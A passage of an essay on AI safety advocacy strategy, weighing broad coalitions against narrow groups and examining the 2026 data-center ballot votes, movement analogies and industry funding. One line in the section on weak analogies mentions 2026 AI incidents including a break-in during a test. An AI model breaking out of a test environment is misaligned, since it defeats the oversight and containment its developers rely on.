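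Their plans partly conflict, because a treaty needs Chinese cooperation, but the plans might also be compatible in places. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin thinks that tighter limits on chip exports would strengthen the American position in talks on an AI treaty. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism.

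### The case for a broad coalition

For years AI safety advocates preferred to work inside AI laboratories and governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what this achieved, including President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has postponed some of the act's requirements. Insiders who persuade an official lose their gains when the official leaves, unless voters would punish the successor for reversing course.

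Some effective altruists draw a similar lesson from a 2024 California bill. The bill applied only to the largest models, and would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties and to be able to shut a model down. Its supporters considered it moderate, but AI companies fought it anyway, and the governor vetoed it. They reason that if opponents resist mild proposals as fiercely as strong ones, advocates gain little by asking for less and need more power.

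Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political group that recruits on both the left and the right, thinks this power has to come from people with other complaints about AI. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are about "symptoms" of one disease, a handful of unaccountable billionaires. He also argues that Congress will eventually act on AI and that the constituencies that take part will shape what it does. In a poll Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, so it may not reach the agenda on its own.

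This argument makes a strong case that AI safety needs allies, but it doesn't show that they will fight for rules against catastrophe once their own demands are met. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. He says in Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* that proponents of federal rules may have to compromise on whether bills cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Every issue that brings another group into the coalition may therefore lose votes in Congress.

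### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the most developed argument on the other side in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that people commit to vague ideas and specific demands, judge their movement by its progress on the demands, and feel betrayed if leaders change one. But AI safety has to change its demands often, because the technology changes. A movement formed to stop development at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate every model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable rule.

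The movement would also have trouble telling whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and justify each change by counting deaths, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. Leicht expects that members without such a measure would drift toward easier causes until the movement became an "everything bagel" of populist commitments. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do nothing about the gravest risks.

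He is right about measurement. Tobacco control changed its demands several times, from warning labels to clean air to taxes, and could check each against the smoking rate. His point about demands is less convincing, because some demands don't depend on technical details. A law can make a company liable for the harm its model does, or require it to let outsiders test the model, regardless of how much computing power was used to build it. The proposed ban on superintelligence has no computing threshold either, though legislators would still have to define superintelligence.

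Leicht also fears that a funded movement would discredit sincere opposition. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks they did so because the public anger voiced by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn was plainly genuine. If AI safety donors had organized the opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as manufactured.

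Trump's allies later traced AI safety's funding anyway. Leicht accepts in another essay that opponents will invent material for such attacks. But they persuade more people when the funding is real, so his warning still applies to groups that donors create from nothing, though much less to a teachers' union.

His alternative is a set of narrow organizations, each speaking for its own people. He praises Encode, a youth group that campaigned against sexual abuse images of children. Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that such variety is rare because a few funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, chose which AI safety organizations to start. The organizations came to resemble one another so closely that an embarrassment for one hurt them all. He wants some of them to be openly Republican, others to be allied with labor, and all of them to be free to disagree in public.

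Despite their different slogans, McCoy and Leicht both want unions and parents' groups to speak for themselves. They disagree about whether such groups should join a common movement. The antiabortion movement's history lends some support to Leicht, since evangelicals formed their own Christian Action Council before many of them would work with Catholics.

### The fear of a false agreement

Some people who want very strict rules worry about conflationary alliances, in which people support the same term but mean different things by it. A parent who imagines a rude chatbot and a researcher who imagines a machine that outwits governments can both support "human control", but their alliance would end once the parent got a better chatbot. These critics think the most helpful policies are drastic, such as an international halt to the most advanced development, and that nobody will accept the sacrifices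 involved without understanding the danger. In their view, talk about present harms wastes the audience's attention.

Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people whatever their reason for worrying about AI, as long as they accept its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement's many factions hold together because they share the goal of limiting warming, but she wasn't sure that striking screenwriters, opponents of data centers and people who study superintelligence could agree on a similar goal.

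Agreement on a demand can be enough when everyone understands it to mean the same act. Overturning *Roe* was a single act that judges could carry out, whereas negotiators would have had to settle what a freeze covered. "Keep humans in charge" is open to interpretation in the same way as the freeze. A requirement to report dangerous incidents within a fixed number of days is more specific, as overturning *Roe* was, though it would do far less than a ban.

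### The data-center votes as a test of drift

The November 2026 elections were an early indication of where public anger about AI leads. Residents of 10 states voted directly on data center measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that they backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 cases where all votes had been counted. Other tallies range from nearly 40 measures to 45, but the only exception in each is the town of Harwood, North Dakota.

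Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the other results by describing them as bans or complete halts. Many were narrower, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), including limits that apply only above 25 megawatts of power demand or last only 180 days. Some were severe, though. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposed a 10-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

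The campaigns had local roots. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and Mother Jones traces the national opposition largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Musk's xAI facility. An organizer in northern Florida heard about utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door. In Ohio, where voters approved 21 restrictions, the sociologist Keith Durkin told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that city, suburban and farm residents were equally worried about electricity bills and the power grid.

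The Center for AI Safety doubts that any of this does much about catastrophic risk. Companies can build in another state, and even a national ban would push them to build abroad. They can also improve their models without more computers, by finding better algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power doubles every year and that better algorithms double what a company can do with it. Together they multiply its capacity by

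2 × 2 = 4

each year. If all growth in computing power stopped, algorithms alone would still give

1 × 2 = 2

A complete stop would therefore slow progress a good deal, perhaps by more than this, since researchers need computers to test algorithms. But local votes fall far short of a complete stop. The Center adds that AI could become dangerous before a shortage of data centers slows it, so preventing a catastrophe may require rules for the development process itself.

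The votes could help some of the companies they were aimed at. According to the National Law Review, existing data centers are likely to command higher rents because new ones will be harder to build.

Most of the people behind the votes had never shared AI safety's mission, so the votes were not mission drift in the strict sense. Drift would mean that AI safety groups put their effort into local bans and stopped pressing for rules on how companies develop AI. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, tells its readers that such bans may be insufficient. But the votes bear out part of Leicht's warning, because a politician can now please voters who are angry about AI by opposing a building project.

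Opposition to data centers can be connected to AI safety. In March 2026 Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data centers that would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers, which would use local opposition as leverage for national legislation. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, opposes data centers and favors a pause in AI development. Tomorrow Together, a political committee, backs candidates who want to regulate both AI and data centers. Its candidates won all six races in which it spent money, but six races are too few to separate its influence from a very good year for Democrats.

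Wiblin puts AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the voters' backlash. By his count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 plus as many as 40 House Republicans to override a veto, so Trump can probably block a strong bill. Wiblin sees better chances for measures on protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress, and making companies guard their models against theft. Hardly any of the November campaigns were about these measures, which suggests that AI safety groups will still have to ask for them.

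### Five mechanisms applied to AI

Data-center campaigns are AI's closest equivalent to the local control of Earth Day. People choose their own target, raise money and learn to run a campaign, and industry opposes them with far more money. In 1970, however, members of Congress were already working on bills about the pollution local people complained about, whereas legislation on testing advanced models doesn't address complaints about electricity costs. Local control would be working for AI safety if groups were still meeting a year after winning or losing a data-center fight and had begun asking their representatives about the models themselves.

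Tobacco control gained a new authority from Luther Terry's committee, which the industry had helped to vet. The closest counterpart in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write with the backing of some 30 governments. Bengio chairs it, and he has also signed the superintelligence statement and endorsed the declaration. Leicht argues that ties like these let opponents dismiss leading scientists as partisans, and favors keeping statements of expert consensus separate from advocacy. Unlike Terry's process, the New Orleans meeting excluded the industry. This kept companies from influencing the text, but it won't reassure anyone who suspects that the drafters had already made up their minds. A better sign would be a panel that included known skeptics and reached a worrying conclusion that the companies barely disputed.

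The coalition's ties to existing networks are mostly nominal. Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, endorsed the declaration as an individual, and the AFL-CIO is represented by its technology institute. The freeze campaign's endorsements meant more because town meetings and congregations debated them. As the death penalty case showed, religious leaders sometimes formally support a campaign but do little for it. Action by members would be a better sign of support, for instance if they passed resolutions at union conventions, bargained over AI in contracts, or wrote to Congress from their parishes.

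Many people have their own reasons to join the AI safety movement. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Toscano names families, religious Americans and workers, and Transformer adds women who suffer from fake sexual images and graduates who can't find work. How much they help depends on whether the remedies they want also reduce the larger danger. Nonsmokers only wanted clean air, but smoke-free offices also helped smokers quit. Liability for harm and testing before release could work similarly, because a company that must show a chatbot is safe for children has to develop some of the tools and procedures for testing more dangerous abilities. Labels on AI-generated pictures would do little to reduce the larger danger. A sign of progress would be a child-safety or labor bill that also covered the most capable models before their release.

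Of these mechanisms, the institute has most openly used the last, changing the goal. "Pro-human" covers jobs, childhood and liberty as well as survival, much as "reproductive health" covered more than family planning. But at Cairo the newcomers gained the authority to define the goal, whereas the institute still organizes the main events and no newcomer has visibly overruled it. If the unions or churches won an argument against the institute over something it cared about, and the ban on superintelligence stayed in the program, the goal would have changed without the founders' purpose disappearing.

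### Where the analogies are weak

AI safety may not have time for methods that took other movements decades. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from British abolitionism, but Transformer points out that the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after the main committee was founded, and slavery itself lasted about 30 years more. Opponents of abortion waited nearly 50 years for *Dobbs*. Jacob Coxon's warning concerned the end of this decade. Of these precedents, only the freeze campaign moved at a comparable speed. It won over most of the public in about three years but never got the policy it wanted.

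AI safety also has an advantage over the climate movement, because fewer people have to change what they do. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner observes that a few companies and perhaps two dozen governments control advanced AI, while billions of people burn fossil fuels.

The worst harms are also still to come. The AI incidents of 2026 gave people examples to cite, but nobody is known to have died in them, and a company can describe a break-in during a test as evidence that testing works. The climate campaigner doubts that even a serious crisis would be enough to change policy, since floods and hurricanes have produced little policy without a movement ready to use them. Many people already find AI useful, so a campaign for restraint has to justify giving up a benefit to avoid a loss that hasn't happened.

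Unlike tobacco companies, which spent decades denying that cigarettes were dangerous, some AI companies agree with their critics. Anthropic has asked for a slower pace and gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes the group as a counterweight to Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, would prefer that neither existed but is glad that some of the money supports regulation.

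A warning from a company that stands to lose by it is more believable than one from an activist. But a company can steer regulation toward rules it can easily meet, and money from Anthropic brings back the association with effective altruism that the coalition is trying to leave behind. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected in July 2026 that employees of AI companies would soon become very rich as their employers went public, that many would want to spend on AI safety, and that only a few advocacy groups were ready to receive the money. He recommends building a wider range of organizations before the money arrives. According to Mother Jones, Musk, who signed the pause letter in 2023, spent $474 million on the 2026 elections, supporting Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favor AI.
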